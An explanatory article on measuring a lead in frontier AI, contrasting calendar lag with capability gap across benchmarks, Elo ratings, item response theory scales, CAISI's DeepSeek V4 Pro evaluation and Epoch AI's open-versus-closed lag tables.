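# Measuring a lead in frontier AI: calendar time versus capability gap

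## What it means for one AI developer to be ahead

A lead in frontier AI is the distance between the most capable AI models of one developer, or one country, and those of a rival. Analysts measure it in months, in test points, or as a ratio of the computing power that went into the models, and these measures often disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used rankings from March 2026 to put the US lead over China at under 3 percent, and concluded that the gap had effectively closed. On May 1, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the lead at about eight months.

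The two publications looked at different Chinese models, which may explain some of the difference. But the gap also varies from test to test when the models are the same. CAISI gave identical tests to Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude scored 91 percent and DeepSeek 90. DeepSeek led 97 to 92 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but Claude led 63 to 46 on a non-public version of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles. When CAISI fitted all its results to a single scale, Claude scored 999 and DeepSeek 800, which means Claude's odds of solving a given task were roughly three times DeepSeek's.

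The size of a lead in months also depends on how it is measured. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, quotes DeepSeek's estimate that its model trails the frontier by three to six months. CAISI found that, on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looks about as good as American models that were then two months old. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research program, tracked the US lead over China on three metrics and found that its size varied nearly fivefold among them.

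### Models, benchmarks and developers

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems that write, reason, program and operate software. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Evidence of what it can do usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of science questions, while SWE-bench Verified requires the model to fix real faults in software. Each benchmark tests a fairly narrow skill. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that a model can catch up with a rival at coding and still trail it in other fields, so any claim about who is ahead depends on which tests are chosen.

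The *frontier* of a group of models is the highest capability that any model in the group has reached by a given date. The group can be a country, a company or a type of release, so there is a Chinese frontier, an OpenAI frontier and so on. A frontier never falls, even if a developer's new model is less capable than an earlier one. In a comparison of two groups, the *leader* is the one with the higher frontier and the *follower* is the other. When no group is named, "frontier models" usually means the strongest in the world. In practice, it means the strongest that companies have released, since outsiders can rarely test unreleased models.

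One common comparison is between open-weight and closed models. A *closed* model is available only through its developer or the developer's chosen partners. An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The difference matters commercially. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. By publishing the weights, as it planned to do later that month, it could let other organizations run the model on their own machines. The difference also affects safety. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and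 withdraw the model, and that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up those options.

At the end of 2026, the main contenders for first place are American. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first among models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on a test of work in fields from chip design to law. In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked two more American companies, Meta and SpaceXAI, third and fourth among developers. The Chinese start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came next, ahead of Google, which had not yet released Gemini 4.

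The other prominent Chinese developers are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Rankings change quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models. First place has been more stable, at least by country. On a scale that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks, every model at the overall frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

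Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their main models, while the strongest American models are closed. Comparing open models with closed ones is therefore similar to comparing China with the United States, but not the same. According to Epoch AI's model list, OpenAI and Google have each released open-weight models alongside their closed ones, and Alibaba offers some of its stronger Qwen models only through a paid service. If Alibaba closed all its models tomorrow, the open-weight frontier might stop rising for a while, but the Chinese frontier would be unaffected.

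### Two distances between two curves

A lead can be shown on a chart that plots capability, on whatever scale a tester has chosen, against calendar time. The leader's frontier is a curve that rises over time. The follower's frontier also rises, but it lies below the leader's and reaches any given level later. There are two natural ways to measure the gap between the curves on a particular date.

One is to measure straight up, from the follower's curve to the leader's. That vertical distance is the *capability gap*. Write L(t) for the leader's frontier at time t and F(t) for the follower's. The capability gap G is then

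G = L(t) − F(t),

and its units are those of the scale: percentage points, rating points, or anything else.

The other is to start from the follower's position today and move left, back in time, until the line meets the leader's curve. That horizontal distance is the *calendar lag*. It is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching the same level. The usual symbol is the Greek letter τ (tau), and its value is the one that satisfies

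L(t − τ) = F(t).

In words, the leader stood τ months ago where the follower stands now.

Suppose the leader's frontier is at 100 points in month 0 and rises by 2 points a month, while the follower's starts at 88 and rises at the same pace. After a year the leader is at 124 and the follower at 112, so the capability gap is 12 points. The leader passed 112 in month 6, so the calendar lag is six months. Because both developers progress at the same constant rate, the gap equals that rate multiplied by the lag, or 2 points a month times six months. Someone who knows only the lag cannot work out the gap without also knowing how fast the leader has progressed.

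The two measures also respond differently to a change of scale. If the tester counts every point above 100 double, the leader's 124 becomes 148, the follower's 112 becomes 124, and the gap grows from 12 points to 24, although neither model has changed. The lag is still six months, because the leader passed the follower's score in month 6 on either scale. Any relabeling that keeps the models in the same order does not change the lag. This advantage of counting in months is real but limited, since a different choice of tests can change the order itself. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had no lag behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the competition mathematics problems where it beat that model.

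In practice, the frontier rises in steps, because capability becomes visible only when someone releases a model, and the follower's score seldom matches an earlier score of the leader's exactly. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) therefore matches each open-weight model to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind in calendar time and 9 points behind in capability.

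Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in both calendar time and capability. From January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's own capability scale. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a useful comparison for the many readers who don't know the scale.

Some analysts state a lead in a third way, as a ratio of *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods relative to those of a base year. By this measure, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation but methods five times as efficient would trail by a factor of two.

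### Who needs the answer

Forecasters want to know whether one project could pull so far ahead that nobody else could respond. They worry that AI systems will take over more of the work of AI research, so that whoever has the best models can improve them fastest. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI describes the benefit frontier companies got from such help in April 2026 as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expects that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the followers kept their share of the world's computing power. The US lead over China matters to scaling01 for much the same reason, "because it changes who controls the future." Forecasters with this worry need to estimate the size of today's lead and, harder still, whether it will hold, shrink or grow once progress speeds up.

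For network defenders, the lag is time to prepare. When a closed model can find and exploit software flaws, its developer can restrict who uses it, and defenders with access can start fixing the flaws it finds. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers can run it with the safeguards removed. AISI describes the time between these two events as a window for defenders. That window has become more important since April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Open-weight models are already capable enough to do harm. In October 2026, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

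Governments use estimates of the lead when they set export rules. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition, and Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The two figures from spring 2026 have opposite implications for that policy. If the lead is under 3 percent, the chip restrictions look like a failure. If it is eight months, something is still holding Chinese developers back, although the figure alone is not enough to conclude that the restrictions are responsible. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) again described the lead in months, with Chinese models at risk of falling up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice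 of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Export rules can also apply to the models themselves. In June 2026 the United States restricted the export of Claude Fable 5. Lambert (2026) recalls in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while the field was still shaken by the news. GLM-5.2 was not as good as Fable 5. But an export restriction denies foreign users that level of capability only until a follower offers a model as good, so a government needs to estimate how long the follower will take.

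A developer considering a pause, perhaps to test a model more thoroughly before building the next one, can make a similar calculation. In the example with round numbers, a leader that stops at 124 points keeps first place for six months, until the follower, at 112 and gaining 2 points a month, draws level. In practice the follower might speed up during the pause, or it might slow down, because part of its progress comes from the leader. Epoch AI's rough guess is that training on the outputs of frontier models makes up for a good part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, though probably not all of it, and a paused leader is not producing stronger models to learn from. The lag that matters for this decision is the nearest rival's, whichever country that rival is in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on one test in November 2026 and second on another, so OpenAI could hardly base the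 length of a pause on the gap between American and Chinese models.

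## Score differences and rankings

Rank is the simplest way to state a lead, but it doesn't show how large the lead is. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points, GPT-6 Astra second with 57, and Gemini 4 Argon sixth with 50.

A model's rank can also change when competitors release new models, as Kimi K3's did. Rank depends on the tester's settings too. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort, ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, but only 35 at low effort.

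Dropping a few tests barely changes the order of the models, as defenders of leaderboards point out, but it can change the measured distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fitted a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores to track the price of AI at constant quality. When Zhu left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data, the new ranking agreed almost perfectly with the original, at 0.998. But the spacing between models shifted, and the estimated yearly fall in prices changed by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the headline figure of 0.73.

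Small differences in rank may not be real. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, warns that such scores contain substantial measurement noise.

### Percentage points

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a model solves, so the obvious measure of the gap between two models is the difference in percentage points. A one-point difference is ten questions on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions. On the 40-question version of the physics test CritPt that Artificial Analysis uses, a single question changes the score by 2.5 points.

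Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90 percent. The same gap can be reported as 6 percentage points, as 6.25 percent of GPT-5.5's score, or as two and a half times as many wrong answers from DeepSeek's model.

Score differences are less informative near the top and bottom of a test's range. Nothing can score above 100 percent, so a leader close to that score has little room to extend its lead, even though the follower can still catch up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that flawed questions can make the real ceiling lower than 100 percent. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns about 25 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues also note that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a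 set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. According to *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubling a benchmark score does not make a model twice as capable.

Models quickly reach the ceiling of a test. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond from its index in September because models had saturated it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to an era. Researchers design it to separate the models of the day, they say, then developers improve on it until the scores bunch together and people lose interest. They therefore use a different set of tests for each era and give the era's best result a score of 100. On the first set, Llama-2-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, scores 39.9, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scores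 75.7. Each score is a percentage of the best result in its era, so a 12-point gap in one era can't be compared directly with a 36-point gap in another.

Models take longer to reach the maximum score on an average of several tests, but a one-point difference in that average is harder to interpret. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of nine tests. A model can gain one index point by scoring 10 points higher on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10 percent, or 20 points higher on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software workflows with a weight of 5 percent.

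### Head-to-head ratings

Some work has no single right answer. A tester can still show two models' attempts at the same task to a judge and ask which is better. After many such comparisons, an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, summarizes who tends to beat whom. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the standard formula for the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

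A model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Models with equal ratings have even chances, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91 percent of the time, or ten times for every loss. Ratings have no ceiling, because a new model can always beat the previous best.

The rating scales have no natural zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes GPT-5.5, at medium effort, at 1000 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work. A rating of 1200 on one test therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1200 on the other.

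Ratings have an arbitrary zero, so expressing a lead as a percentage of a rating is meaningless. Suppose the leader has 1500 points and the follower has 1460. The follower is 2.7 percent behind, and the leader wins about 56 percent of their contests. If the tester subtracts 1000 from every rating, the follower is 8 percent behind, but the leader still wins about 56 percent of the contests.

Ratings also depend on the judges. The judges on AA-Briefcase are AI models, and Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to reduce bias toward submissions from a judge's own model family. When Artificial Analysis changed the statistical method behind the ratings, the scores shifted but the ranking stayed mostly the same, much as in Zhu's experiment. A win shows only that one attempt was better than the other, and both could be bad.

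To include AA-Briefcase in its index, Artificial Analysis rescales the Elo rating linearly so that 500 scores zero and 2500 scores full marks. Because the test makes up 15 percent of the index, one index point corresponds to about 133 Elo points. Different end points would have given a different gap in index points.

### One scale from many tests

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from educational testing. It keeps the idea of a contest but makes the question the opponent. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task is

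p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. One unit above the task's difficulty, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and two units above, 88 percent. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the odds are simply e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

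leader's odds / follower's odds = e^(θ_L − θ_F).

One unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task, whether easy or hard.

The evaluator starts with a table of which models solved which tasks, then uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit it. Models that were run on several tests make it possible to compare how hard those tests are. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder. The method can then estimate the ability of a model tested only on the harder test without penalizing it for a low raw score.

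Using item response theory (IRT) does not necessarily change which model is ahead. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that when all models take the same test, the one-parameter version of IRT (the Rasch model) ranks them exactly as their average scores do. On one dataset, the correlation between ability and average score was 0.99. IRT does, however, make it possible to combine different tests and to stretch out differences between models that score near a test's maximum.

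CAISI uses the one-parameter version and fits it to individual tasks. Epoch AI fits its scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to whole-benchmark scores and adds a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) its slope. A steep slope means that scores rise quickly once models approach the benchmark's level. ARC-AGI, the puzzle collection that preceded ARC-AGI-2, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4. But a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

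Epoch AI anchors the ECI scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium effort setting, at 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*). One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The scale has no maximum and its zero is arbitrary, so the size of a lead in percent depends on where zero is set. In the Rosetta Stone paper, which introduced the method, Ho and colleagues instead set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark. On that scale, GPT-5 at high effort scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, an apparent lead of 46 percent. On the ECI, GPT-5's apparent lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 15 percent.

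An ECI point changes the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own slope. In early 2026, closed models led open-weight models by an average of 8 points. On a benchmark like WeirdML, that gap nearly doubles the odds, so where the open model scores 50 percent, the closed one should score about 65. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, the gap raises the odds more than fivefold, and the closed model should score about 84. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate.

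A model needs at least four test scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an ECI, because a test that it completely fails or aces barely helps to estimate its capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better. Each ECI now has a 90 percent range, except for those of the two anchor models, which are fixed. The method fits all the data together, so a model's ECI can change slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

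The biggest assumption is that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not literally true. They found that Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to address this by giving each model four abilities. This describes the models more fully, but a lead then becomes four numbers, and a model can be ahead on one and behind on another.

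### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, shows how much depends on these choices. CAISI scored the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were closed to the public: a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

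| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
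| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | Fitted score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, scored 749, so DeepSeek's best model was much closer to it than to GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag because it found that V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

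V4 looks better in DeepSeek's own technical report, where it roughly matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It did worst on three tests that the report left out: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

The two publications disagree mostly because they used different tests. Developers' tendency to publish flattering numbers is probably a smaller factor, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, partly to make sure that it was running the model correctly. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own results were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

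CAISI's scale works like an Elo scale, on which 400 points is a tenfold change in odds. (CAISI itself describes 200 points as a threefold change, which is the same thing rounded.) The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 therefore correspond to a ratio of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's, but the difference in their success rates depends on how hard the task is. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1. GPT-5.5 therefore succeeds 93 percent of the time, 43 percentage points more often than V4. If V4 solves a task 95 percent of the time, its odds are 19 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 268 to 1, but GPT-5.5's success rate is 99.6 percent, less than 5 points higher. On a hard task that V4 solves 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 43 percent of the time, a difference of 38 points.

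A gap of a few percent and a lag of eight months can both be correct. On the three mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 averaged about 98 percent and V4 about 96, so a comparison based only on mathematics would show a gap of about 2 points. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 averaged 76 percent and V4 averaged 41, a gap of 35 points. Eight months is roughly how long American developers took to get from V4's level to their own, and that time is the same even when both models score near the maximum on a mathematics test.

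The 14-fold ratio applies to a single task, however, and benchmark averages change less because real tests mix easy and hard tasks. No row in the table shows a jump from about 50 to 93 percent. V4 scored 44 percent on PortBench. If all PortBench tasks were equally hard, the ratio would put GPT-5.5 at about 92 percent, but it scored 78. If both models always solve a quarter of a test's tasks and always fail another quarter, the ratio affects only the remaining half, and an average of 50 percent rises to about 72. Some of the difference may also come from summarizing each model with a single number.

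### The percentage estimates

In 2026, news reports put the American lead over China at anything from 3 to 15 percent. Most of these figures come from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, which estimated the gap at 15 percent at the start of the year and 9 percent in May. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives the June figure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October, reported a gap of about 3 percent, which is also Bloomberg's estimate and not a separate one.

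Neither article names the test behind the percentages. The Next Web mentions that Chinese models took two places in the rankings of LiveBench, a public benchmark, but does not connect LiveBench to the 6 percent. China Daily mentions the Artificial Analysis index but does not connect it to the 3 percent. Readers therefore can't tell whether Bloomberg's percentages are differences in accuracy, ratios of index scores or something else.

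Stanford HAI's separate estimate of the lead, as quoted by China Daily, is 2.7 percent. If the scores behind the rankings it used are Elo ratings, as is common for public leaderboards, this percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. A lead of 40 points at a rating of about 1500 is 2.7 percent, but it would be 8 percent if the zero were 1000 points higher. The same arithmetic puts V4's score of 800 on CAISI's scale 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1260, a figure no more meaningful than Stanford's.

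SPAR reports an American lead of 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on which of its three metrics is used. Developers tend to overstate their scores by 5 points, which is as large as most of that range. A comparison that takes one country's scores from its developers and the other's from independent testers could therefore easily produce the whole gap or hide it.

Bloomberg credited DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September, with cutting the gap to 3 percent. On October 27, Artificial Analysis gave a version of that model 32 points on its new index, against 58 for the leader, a gap of 45 percent. Nobody can say exactly why the two results differ so much without knowing which test Bloomberg used, and a percentage gap is of little use unless the test is named.

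### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI names its tests and gives its formula, so critics can examine its method more closely. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. The suspicion is understandable, since the US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models. CAISI's best answer is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose tests after seeing V4's results. It could still have committed to benchmarks on which American models tend to do well.

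The Decoder also points out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. The index and CAISI's evaluation also gave different results for V4. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published the day before CAISI's evaluation, gave V4 52 points and GPT-5.5 60. Using that index, yaroslavvb put V4 only 2.2 months behind the closed frontier.

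Private tests may account for much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones. It suggests that developers of open models let test questions into their training data or tune their models to public tests. This supports CAISI's figure, but outsiders can't inspect a private test, and in May CAISI had yet to describe PortBench in detail. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 on cloud computers itself. The post also warns that the services testers use to reach closed models may have exposed the ARC-AGI tests and inflated those models' scores. If so, the gap on ARC-AGI-2 overstates the difference in capability.

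The size of the gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each of the five domains the same weight, however many tests it contained. Of the nine benchmarks in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only one in their domain, so together they count for two-fifths of the total, while three mathematics tests share one-fifth. V4 did badly on both, and its CTF-Archive-Diamond score is partly an estimate because CAISI had results for only some of the tasks. Weighting every benchmark equally would cut the two tests' share to two-ninths and probably shrink the gap, but it would give a third of the weight to mathematics tests that hardly separate the models any more.

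Item response theory (IRT) was designed for exams that many people take, whereas CAISI's chart uses 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some with hundreds of tasks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI data often has few test-takers, many questions and a lopsided spread of abilities, all of which can make the estimates less reliable. CAISI helped to write a report that defends explicit statistical models in general, partly because they estimate how hard each question is and how uncertain the result is. That is a reasonable argument for using them instead of plain averages. But the margin of 28 points around V4's score doesn't account for the possibility that a different, equally reasonable set of tests would have moved the score by much more.

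The evidence for a substantial gap in spring 2026 looks fairly strong, because V4 fell well behind on three quite different tests and the analysis of private benchmarks also supports this. The eight-month estimate is less certain because it depends on the weights and on a small set of tests. Artificial Analysis used a different set and found a much smaller gap.

### A change of tests in October 2026

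On October 27, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, replacing version 4.3 with version 5, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12.

The new version of the index added FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a model's changes, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks. Artificial Analysis removed three tests and replaced three others with harder or cleaner versions. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers made up most of the index (60 percent).

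The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as an open model, although Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights. Among models that anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for first place at 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36.

| Test | Best score | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 63% | 34% |
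| CritPt v2, hard subset | 72% | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67% | 67% |

The open models trailed by the most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is a private test. Difficulty and novelty seem to matter at least as much as whether a test is private. Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work that was already in the index.

CritPt illustrates how removing easier questions from a test can widen the gap between two models' scores without any change in the models. The full test has 70 physics questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt and scored models on the remaining 40. GPT-6 Astra got 72 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro got 45 percent, a gap of 27 points. If both models would have solved all 30 of the easier questions, they would have scored about 84 and 69 percent on the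 full test, a gap of 15 points.

Neither model got better or worse on October 27, so the jump from 3 points to 12 doesn't mean open developers suddenly lost ground. The larger number is probably more useful for anyone choosing a model for difficult work, because the new tests leave more room above the current top scores. But the 12-point gap doesn't belong on the same chart as the earlier 3-point gap. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index the same day to track capability over time on one continuous scale. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the new index is an item response theory (IRT) estimate, and the charts comparing open models with closed ones, and countries with each other, now use it.

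## Months until a rival matches the leader

Turning a table of scores into a number of months takes five steps:

1. Choose a scale, such as one benchmark or the ECI.
2. Sort each group's models by date and keep the running best. This gives each group a frontier shaped like a staircase.
3. Decide which date counts for each model: its announcement, its release or, for an open-weight model, the day anyone could download it.
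4. Decide how close the follower must come for its score to count as a match.
5. Read off the lag, either day by day or level by level.

Even after everyone has agreed on the scale, the later choices can change the answer by months.

A day-by-day reading takes the follower's best model on each date, finds how much earlier the leader passed that model's score, and averages these lags over all dates. A level-by-level reading marks off score levels, say every 5 percentage points, and measures how long after the leader the follower first crossed each one. The analysis of 17 benchmarks that found larger gaps on private tests uses the level-by-level method.

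The day-by-day and level-by-level readings can differ for a single model. DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, scores 139.9 on the ECI. The first closed model to pass that score, OpenAI's o1, came out 34 days earlier, so the day-by-day reading puts R1 about one month behind on its release date. But R1 was the first open-weight model to beat OpenAI's o1-mini, which scores 136.7 and came out more than four months before R1. The level-by-level reading therefore gives a lag of about four months at some of the scores R1 passed and one month at others.

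### Kimi K2.6 in spring 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. The model scores 151.6 in the data Epoch AI published with its May 2026 analysis. Closed models first passed that score on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. The best closed model before then was GPT-5 Pro, at 150.2. The lag on April 20 was therefore 153 days, or five months.

The capability gap is instead the difference in score from the best closed model on the same date. On April 20 that model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so the gap was about 6 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, which increased the gap to about 8 points, while the lag grew by three days.

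The same calculation works for any other date. This table covers the period of Epoch AI's analysis and counts a match only when the follower's score is strictly higher.

| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Closed model that first passed its score | Lag in months | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | o3, April 16, 2025 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| January 26 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | o3, April 16, 2025 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
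| January 27 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| April 19 | GLM-5.1 (149.9) | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| April 20 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| April 23 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| May 28 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

The lag grows by one day every day, then drops when the follower releases a better model, so its plot over time has a sawtooth shape. A new model from the leader immediately widens the capability gap but does not immediately change the lag.

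A lag quoted for a single day can mislead. Open-weight models were more than eight months behind on April 19 and five months behind on April 20. People tend to ask how far behind a rival is on the day it releases something, when the lag is at its lowest, so an average over several months is a better guide.

### What counts as a match

Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 when it came out on April 7, 2026, just below GPT-5's 150.00. Under a strict rule, it had not caught up with GPT-5, so its lag ran from GPT-5's release in August 2025 and came to eight months. With another tenth of a point, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been six months, counted from the release of GPT-5 Pro in October. But Epoch AI's 90 percent range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a tenth of a point is too small to justify a two-month difference in the lag.

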